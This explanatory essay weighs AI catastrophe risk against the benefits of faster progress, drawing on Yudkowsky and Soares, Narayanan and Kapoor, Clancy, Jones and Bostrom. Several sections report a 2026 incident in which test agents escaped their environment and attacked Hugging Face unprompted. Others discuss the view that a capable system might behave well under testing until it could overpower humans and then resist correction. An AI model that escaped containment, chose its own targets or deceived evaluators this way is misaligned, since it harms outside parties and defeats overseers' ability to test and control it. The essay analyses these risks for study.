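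The definition also leaves out much of what critics of precaution object to. John Graham, an American risk specialist, complained that the United States stopped building nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and became more dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner answer that power companies had already deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, mainly because costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. They add that nuclear waste was also a concern. This is a good reply on the history, but it does not compare the dangers of nuclear power with the deaths from burning coal. They also exclude the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because no government restricted the vaccine, though frightened parents refused it.

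So the review refutes the claim that regulators constantly ban harmless things. We can't use it to estimate what share of alarms are false, because critics chose the 88 cases and the agency chose its own case studies of ignored warnings. It also doesn't include any technology that could end civilisation, for which a single missed warning might do more harm than any number of false alarms.

### What made past mistakes bearable

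People survived their earlier mistakes with technology partly because the harm was local, there was time to correct it, the technology did not act by itself, and people could refuse the technology. Often one or two of these four conditions did not hold, and the damage was then usually worse.

When a technology does only local harm, people elsewhere remain to learn from it and rebuild. Irrigation gradually filled the fields of southern Mesopotamia with salt, and harvests there fell, but farmers in other regions carried on. CFCs were different because they damaged the ozone layer, which protects everyone. AI could also do widespread harm, since a company may run millions of copies of one model, all with the same flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this danger to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and it is part of why they oppose concentrating AI in a few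 companies.

Engineers need time to correct mistakes because they learn much of what they know from failures. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in the air within three months, killing 56 people. Airlines grounded the aircraft while investigators tested a fuselage in a tank of water until it cracked, and manufacturers learned from the results how to design against metal fatigue. A harmful AI system, unlike the grounded Comets, might spread or improve while people were still working out what had happened.

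Most earlier tools did nothing unless somebody used them, but living things released for a purpose are an exception. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads to eat the beetles in sugar plantations. The toads ignored most of the beetles, spread across the north of the country and poisoned the animals that ate them. Nobody has managed to remove them. AI agents can also act without somebody using them, so living things may be a better reference class for them than cars or looms, though a much less encouraging one. One helpful difference is that people can switch off computers if they know which ones to switch off.

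In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), nobody had asked them to attack it, no one was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the chief executive of Hugging Face both called the incident unprecedented. Both had a reason to say so, since OpenAI had failed to prevent the attack and the chief executive was asking for $100 million worth of computing power for defence. Computer worms had spread without further instructions since the 1980s, but their creators had chosen what they would do, whereas these agents chose a target that their developers had not given them.

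Hugging Face was not using the agents, so it had no chance to refuse them. Even when people can refuse a technology, doing so often fails to protect them. The Amish refused to own cars but still breathed the lead in other people's exhaust. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem among American students who used TikTok. On average, the students wanted $59 to give it up for a month while others kept using it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, give it up. People may soon find it just as hard to refuse AI if their employers, banks and doctors all rely on it.

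The incident therefore broke two of the conditions. The other two mostly held, since the harm was limited and people had time to respond. Amodei fears that they held only because the agents were not capable enough. He writes that within 6–12 months a similar group of agents might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He runs a rival of OpenAI, so he may be more willing to stress its failure, but he also says that similar, less severe incidents have happened at his own company.

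Learning from a failure also requires someone to say what happened. The inquiry into the Comet published its findings, and Boeing and others used them. Aviation has laws that make such inquiries routine, but OpenAI's critics had to ask for details after the July incident. Soon after it, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, asking OpenAI to share far more "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". METR published an independent investigation in August.

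### Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that humanity might not survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want, and no one fully understands the result. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system trained this way will end up with goals its developers did not intend. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who also enjoy sweeteners with few or no calories. They expect a system far more capable than humans to pursue its unintended goals, resist correction and use up resources that people need to live.

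Yudkowsky and Soares distrust the past record because AI developers can experiment only on systems too weak to overpower them, and what they learn has to work the first time on a system that is strong enough. The two writers compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't repair after launch.

Suppose a new kind of machine has a 20% chance of failing badly, and engineers learn enough from each failure to halve that chance. After four failures, it is down to 1.25%. Aviation became safe in roughly this way. But if the first failure kills everyone, the chance never falls below 20%, and other industries' long history of making their machines safer does not lower it.

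The argument depends on a fairly sharp boundary between systems too weak to be fatal and systems strong enough to be. If capabilities grow gradually, developers may see a series of worsening but survivable failures and learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a clever system would have a reason to behave well until it could win. That is possible, but it makes their view hard to test, because good behavior would look the same whether or not they were right.

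### Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will spread slowly and stay governable. They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the use of those products. A new method can appear quickly, but hospitals and banks take years to change how they work. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

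Risky uses spread even more slowly because mistakes can do serious harm. A widely used program for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, and Uber and Cruise, which had weaker safety records, dropped out while the more careful Waymo succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI agents to face the same kind of selection, so that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had told it to fetch some quickly would be sent back for repair long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

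Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements removed the doubt. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to putting risks in this category and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example supports that objection, since astronomers responded to the uncertainty by pointing more telescopes at it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on risks, so on this point the two sides differ mainly over what governments should do before the results come in.

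### What happened in 2026

Economic evidence from 2026 mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers produced far more code with AI but that users gained little measurable benefit. In their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them about jobs, since economic growth is average and American unemployment is below 5%. Slow adoption is weaker protection against attacks, however. The attack on Hugging Face by agents illustrates a point they make in the same essay, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI.

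The incident also counts against the claim in their original essay that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment rather than development. These agents harmed an outside company during a test, the stage at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to find and fix bad behaviour. They could fairly reply that OpenAI did find the behaviour, and that better isolation is an ordinary engineering problem.

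The defenders' experience more clearly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who had warned that making models useless for cybersecurity work would leave defenders without help while determined attackers found their own tools. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself, because the American government had made the companies limit what those models could do in cybersecurity. It used Chinese models instead.

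For Yudkowsky and Soares, the incident is evidence that training can produce systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, but not that there is a sharp boundary beyond which failure is final. People did learn from this serious failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares would expect that while systems are still too weak to defeat humanity. Amodei also writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. If that continues, there will be less time between a failure that people can survive and one they can't.

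Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In a 2025 experiment led by Philipp Schoenegger, an AI model was better than paid human persuaders at talking people into wrong quiz answers, which cost them money. The human persuaders were not trained and the sums were small, so the experiment does not refute the prediction about persuasion, but it makes that prediction look less likely to hold.

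On their website, AI as Normal Technology, they tell readers not to adopt their view just because one model, GPT-5, was disappointing. By the same reasoning, one alarming incident is not enough reason to abandon it. They also acknowledge that the view may seem almost tautological, which makes it hard to say what would refute it. Amodei's forecast will be easier to judge, because the 6–12 months he gave end in September 2027.

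## Weighing the benefits of faster progress against the risk of catastrophe

People who agree about how dangerous powerful AI is can still disagree about whether to slow it down, because waiting also leads to deaths. Several economists and philosophers have tried to weigh the risk against the harm of delay using simple models, and have reached very different conclusions. On some assumptions, a 1 in 4,000 chance of extinction would justify pausing science for a year. On others, people alive today would gain from superintelligence even if it had a 90% chance of killing them all. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the distant future and about whose lives count.

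### Toby Ord's two endings

Suppose all progress jumped forward by a year, so that the science, wealth, laws and moral attitudes of 2031 arrived in 2030. If life keeps improving, every later year would be better than it would have been, and economists usually treat this as a lasting gain. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord objects that this reasoning leaves out how humanity's history ends.

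If humanity has five years left and life improves steadily, the years might be worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A jump in progress skips the first year. How the sequence then ends depends on why humanity dies out.

| | Value of each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No jump | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| Jump, and the end date stays the same | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 |
| Jump, and the end comes a year sooner | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 |

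If an asteroid will hit on a particular date, faster progress doesn't change the date, and people get a year worth 6 instead of the year worth 1. But if humanity dies out because somebody invents a weapon that soon kills everyone, faster progress also brings the weapon forward, and people live through the same history without its first year.

Ord says explicitly that he is not concluding that progress is bad, and he doesn't estimate which ending is more likely. He argues that evidence of past improvements in health and wealth can't settle whether progress is good, because it doesn't show whether those improvements also brought the end closer. He thinks economists have missed this problem because they usually model progress as continuing forever.

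The possible gain is also larger than the possible loss. In the example, the jump adds 5 if the end date is fixed and subtracts 1 if the date moves earlier, so someone unsure which applies should favour the jump unless the chance of an earlier end is above five in six. Ord's argument alone is therefore a weak reason to slow down. A stronger reason would be that faster progress makes extinction more likely, for instance by leaving less time for safety work. The example doesn't include that possibility, since humanity reaches the same fatal invention either way.

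Ord considers several replies. One is that benefits count for more when they come sooner. If each year counts for 10% less than the year before, the jump becomes slightly worthwhile even when the end moves, with a total of 11.6 with the jump and 11.4 without it. Ord answers that progress would then be good only because society is impatient and neglects the people who lose the final year. Another reply is that technology can protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but natural risks are small. In 2019 Ord and two colleagues estimated that the chance of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. He thinks that progress has introduced larger risks of its own.

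He is more open to speeding up only some kinds of progress, as supporters of differential technological development propose. But that would not be a defence of progress in general, and it might mean slowing down other kinds. His argument does not count against the claim that progress is better than stagnation.

### Growth as a way out of danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that faster progress might make extinction less likely. In their model, advanced technology creates a risk of catastrophe every year, and society can spend money to reduce it. As people get richer, they gain less from buying more goods but still want to stay alive, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth may raise the risk in the short run, but it also brings forward the time when society is rich enough to make itself safe.

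Some evidence suggests that rich societies behave like this. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) cites work by the economist Charles Jones showing that health has taken a growing share of research and total spending. But people buy health care mainly for themselves and their families. Protection from an engineered pandemic benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it, so governments would have to buy it.

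Even without extra spending on safety, faster progress can reduce the total risk if danger builds up over time. If a dangerous period lasts 100 years and each year has a 0.5% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving the period is 0.995^100, or 61%. If progress were twice as fast and the annual risk stayed the same, the period would last 50 years and the chance of survival would rise to 78%.

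If the danger instead comes from making certain discoveries, doubling the speed doubles the number made each year, and the annual risk rises to 1%. The chance of survival is then 0.99^50, which is still about 61%, so going faster doesn't improve it. Nuclear weapons are closer to the first case, since a war could start in any year that they exist. Launching a superintelligence is closer to the second, because much of the risk comes from the launch itself. Going faster would reduce people's exposure to other dangers before the launch, but it would not make the launch safer.

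### What a year of science is worth

In his report, Matt Clancy quantifies one version of this trade-off by comparing the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. The pause makes later generations slightly poorer and less healthy, but also delays by a year what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups will be able to engineer deadly viruses. He focused on biology rather than AI partly because universities still do most of the basic research in biology, while companies drive progress in AI.

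He begins with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils starts. Let *d* be each person's extra chance of dying in a year of that period. One more year of peril puts the child's life at risk, and also the grandchild's, who will never be born if the child dies young. The expected cost is 2*d* lifetimes. The benefits of science take so long to arrive that only the grandchild gets them. Higher income makes the grandchild's life better by a proportion *x*, and better health by a proportion *y*. The costs and benefits are equal when

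2d = x + y

Clancy estimates *x* at 0.125% and *y* at 0.261%, so science is worth having if *d* is below about 0.2%. His full model replaces the family with the whole world, using these main inputs:

| Input | Clancy's value |
|---|---|
| Growth in income per person from science and technology | 1% a year |
| Growth lost because of a one-year stoppage | 0.25 percentage points, in one year |
| Share of gains in life expectancy due to science | about 56% |
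| Time before science benefits the average person | 74 years |
| Start of the time of perils | about 15 years away |
| Chance each year that past trends stop being a guide | 2% |

The last input gives distant benefits less weight. There is a 22% chance that past trends will still hold after 74 years, so Clancy counts benefits 74 years away at 22% of their value.

He took his estimates of the dangers from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where up to 89 superforecasters, people with excellent general forecasting records, debated with 14 biosecurity experts. The superforecasters' answers imply that *d* is 0.0021%, roughly equivalent to an extra pandemic with Covid's 2021 death toll every 48 years. The experts' answers imply 0.0385%, or one such pandemic about every two and a half years.

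Both figures are well below the break-even level, about 0.13% in Clancy's preferred version of the model. Without any time of perils, he finds that a dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year, compared with 68 times on the superforecasters' figures and 48 times on the experts'. So even an extra Covid every few years would cancel less than a third of the benefit.

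### When extinction enters the sum

The answer can change once Clancy includes the chance that an engineered virus kills everyone. The comparison is then roughly

benefit of a year of science > extra extinction risk × value of the long-run future

Clancy's figures imply that a year of science is worth about 0.03 years of the world's present well-being, or eleven days. That seems small because the benefits arrive late and he discounts them heavily. The superforecasters' answers imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 625,000 for each year of the time of perils. Dividing 0.03 by that risk gives about 19,000, so science is worth having unless the long-run future is worth more than about 19,000 years like the present one. The experts' answers imply a risk of 1 in 4,375, which lowers the threshold to about 95 years. Clancy's simpler model gives thresholds of about 91,000 years for the superforecasters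 and 470 for the experts.

Many people would say that humanity's future is worth more than 95 years of the present, but far fewer have a firm opinion on whether it is worth more than 19,000 years. The result therefore depends mostly on which of the two groups of forecasters is right about extinction, since their estimates differ by a factor of about 140.

Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates for three reasons. First, the tournament asked people to predict each other's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower risks. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at it put the chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Second, he suspects the experts of general pessimism. The third of participants most worried about AI also worried more about natural disasters, which are unrelated to AI. They gave a 0.14% chance that a natural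 disaster, such as an asteroid strike, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Third, experts' estimates in a 2014 study add up to between 1.2 and 5.4 biological attacks over the following decade, but apparently only one happened.

These reasons favour the superforecasters only slightly. Skill at predicting colleagues' opinions is different from skill at predicting pandemics, and one decade of attacks is very little data. Pessimists may well be drawn to studying catastrophes, just as hopeful people are probably drawn to building AI, but superforecasters trained on ordinary events could also be too slow to expect an unprecedented one. In the same tournament, the superforecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by more than the AI experts did.

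Clancy puts the chance that the experts are right at 25%. If they are, he sees a 50% chance that scientists have already made the discoveries that matter, in which case pausing wouldn't help. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would shorten the time of perils, because researchers respond quickly to new threats. By his account, about 5% of the scientific papers published after May 2020 were related to Covid. Multiplying these chances gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

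He concludes that faster science is very probably good, but he declines to multiply the 6% by the size of the loss because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience. If we do multiply, 6% of the experts' risk is about 1 in 70,000, so a year of science would do more expected harm than good if the future were worth more than roughly 2,000 years like the present one. This overstates the case for a pause, since it ignores the chance that faster science would make us safer. Still, being 94% sure that science is beneficial isn't enough to settle the matter, because the remaining 6% includes the possibility of extinction.

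Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk through separate projects. That works for grants to improve scientific institutions in general, because nobody can limit their effects to safe subjects. It works less well when the order of two inventions matters. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he imagines that an AI able to defend against engineered viruses will arrive in year ten. If faster science makes it possible to create such viruses in year nine instead of year ten, it adds a year of danger before the defense arrives.

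### How much more people would gain from being richer

Charles Jones studied this trade-off for AI in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In his model, a planner decides how many years to use AI that makes the economy grow much faster but has a fixed chance each year of ending humanity. Stopping can make sense because people gain less from each further increase in income as they get richer, while the annual risk of extinction stays the same.

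Whether faster progress is worth the risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Economists measure this with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and total well-being has an upper limit.

A one-off version of the choice shows how much this matters. Suppose that a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units, and let *c* be future consumption as a multiple of today's. Then

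value of a year = 6 + ln c, if γ = 1

value of a year = 6 + (1 − c^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1), if γ is more than 1

largest risk worth taking = 1 − 6 / (value of a year after the gain)

| γ | Consumption rises 10 times | Consumption rises 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 54% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% |

When γ is 1, a large enough increase in wealth can justify almost any risk of extinction, but when γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth can't justify much more risk than the table shows. Jones found a similar pattern, with a planner who would accept about a one in three chance of extinction when γ is 1 but far less risk when it is 2 or above. Economists often use values in this range, but the evidence for them comes from ordinary choices about work, saving and insurance, which may be a poor guide to the value of becoming a thousand times richer.

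Jones found that even a planner with a high γ will accept much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra goods do. Nick Bostrom bases his case for superintelligence on that kind of benefit.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

People who fear AI often compare building it to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead compares it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure both.

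Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, an ethical view that counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. In this paper he counts only people alive today. On average they have about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability *P* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

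(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *P* below about 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, perhaps because it failed to stop ageing, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Other assumptions matter as much as the length of life. Some people care less about benefits the further away they are, and Bostrom models this by discounting future years, usually at 3% a year. He also considers that life might become better as well as longer. His formulas give these limits for a choice between launching now and never launching:

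| Assumption about life after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no discounting | 97% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3%, and twice as good as life now | 72% |
| 60 years, no discounting | 33% |
| 60 years, discounted at 3% a year | 15% |

The famous 97% therefore depends on giving a year of life in the thirty-fifth century the same weight as next year.

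It also depends on the treatment reaching people quickly. Clancy estimates that a new technology takes about 54 years to spread from the richest countries to the average person, longer than the 40 years Bostrom's average person has left to live. A superintelligence might distribute medicine much faster, but children still die because they don't get vaccines that already exist.

The 97% is a break-even figure, the risk at which launching and never launching give the same life expectancy. Bostrom calls such limits "acceptable" risks, but waiting to launch might still be better than launching now, just as a patient who would accept a dangerous operation rather than none might still wait for a better surgeon. Most of his paper is about how long to wait before launching.

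### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but some people die before it arrives. If people would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 more after a successful launch, and their yearly chance of dying stays constant, that chance is *m0* = 1/40, or 2.5%, before the launch and *m1* = 1/1,400, or about 0.07%, after a successful one. If launching now has a probability *P* of killing everyone, it gives people (1 − *P*)/*m1* more years on average.

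Suppose that everyone waits for a short time *h*, and that *P* falls by *s* a year while they wait. Waiting has three effects on a person's expected years of life:

- They gain *h* years of ordinary life before the launch.
- They gain *s* × *h* / *m1* years because the launch has become safer.
- They lose *m0* × *h* × (1 − *P*) / *m1* years because they may die before the launch.

Waiting is worthwhile if the gains exceed the loss. Multiplying everything by *m1* and dividing by *h* gives

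s > m0(1 − P) − m1

At a risk of 20%, the right-hand side is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 0.019, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year.

Bostrom's Appendix A reaches the same place from the other direction. It gives the expected years of life if the launch happens at time *t*:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − P(t)) / m1

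The first part is life before the launch and the second is life after it. The best launch date is where the slope of this curve is zero, and setting the slope to zero gives *s* = *m0*(1 − *P*) − *m1*, which is the rule above. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes the same proportion of the remaining risk each year. If *r* is the continuous rate of that decline and *p0* is the risk today, the best delay is

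t* = (1/r) × ln[ p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. Putting some values into the formula gives these delays:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay if the risk is now 20% | Best delay if the risk is now 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 18 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
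| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, a long delay isn't worthwhile if safety improves quickly, because little risk soon remains, or if it improves very slowly, because the reduction in risk doesn't make up for the deaths during the delay. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 80% and falls by 5% of its remaining value each year, the best choice is to wait 18 years and then launch the technology with a 32% risk. Under the model's assumptions, saving people already alive justifies taking that much risk.

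The model overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life, but most deaths come late in life. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% of the world's population a year. If we use that for *m0*, the rule justifies waiting at a risk of 20% if the risk falls by about half a percentage point a year, not 1.9. In the top row of the table, a risk of 20% falls by about one point in the first year, so the advice changes from launching at once to waiting.

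People also differ greatly from the average. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after the launch, so she loses almost nothing by waiting a year. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying within the year should want to launch unless the risk of catastrophe is falling by nearly four percentage points a year. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

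### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to build a superintelligence from any pause before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest right after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly and use it in their work. He therefore suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before fully deploying it.

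This advice depends on Bostrom's assumption about when safety research makes the most progress. It also depends on the finished system being safe to study before launch, since his model puts all the danger from AI itself at the launch. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. If a much more capable system could escape in the same way, the pause would come too late to help.

One version of the model includes safety tests. Researchers start by treating risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a risk of 80% fails 80% of the time. Passing a single test would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, before counting any improvement in the system. This result depends on the assumption that dangerous systems tend to fail, and a system that behaved well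 until it could win, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, would pass every time.

Bostrom writes that his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced much more suddenly afterward. A temporary ban could also become permanent, which in his view would condemn everyone now alive to die of old age or something worse.

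### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's result depends most of all on leaving out future generations. In 2003 he considered the same kind of choice from an impersonal point of view, which counts everyone who might ever live. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the future could contain so many people. On the person-affecting view, which leaves out those future people, a delay of even a few decades would be a disaster, since most people alive today would die before it ended. He has not said that his earlier calculation was wrong, and he leaves an impersonal analysis of AI timing for later work.

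The main argument for the person-affecting view is that someone who is never born isn't harmed, because there is nobody to suffer the loss. Most people don't think a couple who choose not to have children have wronged the children they might have had. If this view is right, the great harm in extinction is the death of the people alive at the time.

The best-known objection to counting only people who will exist whatever we choose comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a society that uses up its resources, making life much worse after a couple of centuries. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually everyone alive owes their existence to it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off. Yet it seems clearly wrong, and a view that counts only people who would exist anyway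 can't explain why.

Someone could also reject Bostrom's conclusion without giving up the person-affecting view, because people alive today care about what happens after they die. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what we do, such as looking for a cure for cancer or preserving a tradition, would lose its point if we knew that humanity would soon end. If he is right, existing people would lose more than their remaining years if humanity went extinct. Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for others who are already alive. He thinks this concern roughly cancels out, because grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would accept an earlier launch for their grandparents'.

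### Asking the patient

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes several of these criticisms with some anger. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, after spending years stressing the enormous importance of future generations. Bostrom can say that he is only working out what one ethical view implies, but Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, when policymakers might act on it.

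Häggström also objects that Bostrom calculates what would be good for people instead of finding out what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He is guessing, and people's answers might depend on their age and health. Bostrom does test one kind of caution by supposing that people value extra years less when they already expect many, and he finds that this lengthens the best delays somewhat. But he takes the strength of the effect from studies of ordinary medical choices, in which nobody had to consider the death of everyone else.

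Häggström's most serious criticism is that Bostrom never mentions consent. The omission stands out in the comparison with surgery, because surgeons need their patients' consent. Häggström accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching a superintelligence.

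Bostrom's defenders could reply that a ban also imposes a risk without consent, because someone dying of cancer may want to take the risk of building superintelligence, and a majority of healthier people could stop her. That is a real harm, but a patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks only her own life, whereas launching a superintelligence would also endanger people who didn't vote for it.

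## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A developer could answer Häggström that a worldwide vote would be pointless because somebody would build superintelligence whatever the result. Developers who argue this way don't have to show that the technology is good, only that somebody else's version would be worse than theirs. Someone could accept the argument and still believe that the world would be better off if nobody could build superintelligence.

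Anthropic, the company Dario Amodei runs, says in a statement quoted by Lawfare that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and that developing it anyway is "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", safety-focused developers should be at the front instead of leaving that position to others. The bet depends on others building powerful AI anyway, and doing it less carefully than Anthropic.

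### The claim that nobody can prevent it

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend the strong version of the argument. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They argue that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't change where it ends up.

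People who make this argument mainly cite simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the same way to make aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain independently built jet engines in the 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the norm in science. Barnett and his colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and professional armies after more than 10,000 years apart.

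These cases are good evidence that few inventors are indispensable. If Hall had taken up another trade, Héroult would still have found the process. But all these inventors wanted to succeed, and no government was trying to stop them, so the cases can't show what happens when a whole profession or a group of countries decides against something. A list of inventions also leaves out the things that nobody invented. Even civilisations converged less closely than the essay suggests. Ancient Mexicans put wheels on small clay animals but, as far as archaeologists know, never on carts, perhaps because they had no oxen or horses to pull them.

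In response to some counterexamples, Barnett and colleagues say that countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, but didn't give up nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. They accept that human cloning seems to be a real exception, though they think it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and that one generation is too short a test. They therefore narrow their claim to say that restraint fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

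That is more plausible, but the history of nuclear weapons supports only part of it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are now nine, although many more countries could build a bomb. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Restraint seems to have limited how many governments have nuclear weapons, though it did not stop the weapons from being developed.

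The strong version also gives nobody a reason to hurry. Barnett and his colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, and by Bostrom's figures a delay of a few years can be well worthwhile if safety improves in the meantime. They want to speed up for a separate reason, which is that they expect full automation to bring cures and abundance. Their case therefore still depends on the claim that the technology is good, and the inevitability argument only makes that claim seem less urgent to defend.

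In a reply, *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. He too has a business to promote, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs.

### The claim that one refusal changes little

Hinton made a more modest claim when he consoled himself that somebody else would have done his work. He was probably right about backpropagation, the method of training neural networks that made him famous. Several people worked it out independently before or around the time he helped to popularise it in 1986. But few researchers kept working on neural networks through the decades when the approach was out of fashion, and without Hinton and his students the field might have taken several more years to develop.

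How much a refusal matters depends on how many others are trying. Suppose that every team has the same constant chance of success. Then

average wait for the first success = 1 / (number of teams × each team's yearly rate of success)

If ten teams each have a rate of 5% a year, the average wait is two years, and losing one team adds less than three months. If two teams each have a rate of 25%, the average wait is also two years, but losing one doubles it to four. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are so far ahead that other companies will struggle to catch up. If so, either company's refusal would matter much more than one professor's. But the formula probably overstates the delay, because a company's staff and customers would go to its rivals if it quit.

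In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams tested the moral side of the argument with the case of George, an unemployed chemist offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George hates the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would do it with more enthusiasm. Someone who judges actions only by their results would tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice left out George's special responsibility for what he himself does, which other people's plans shouldn't cancel. Many people share this intuition about weapons, but it is harder to apply to AI, which also has beneficial uses.

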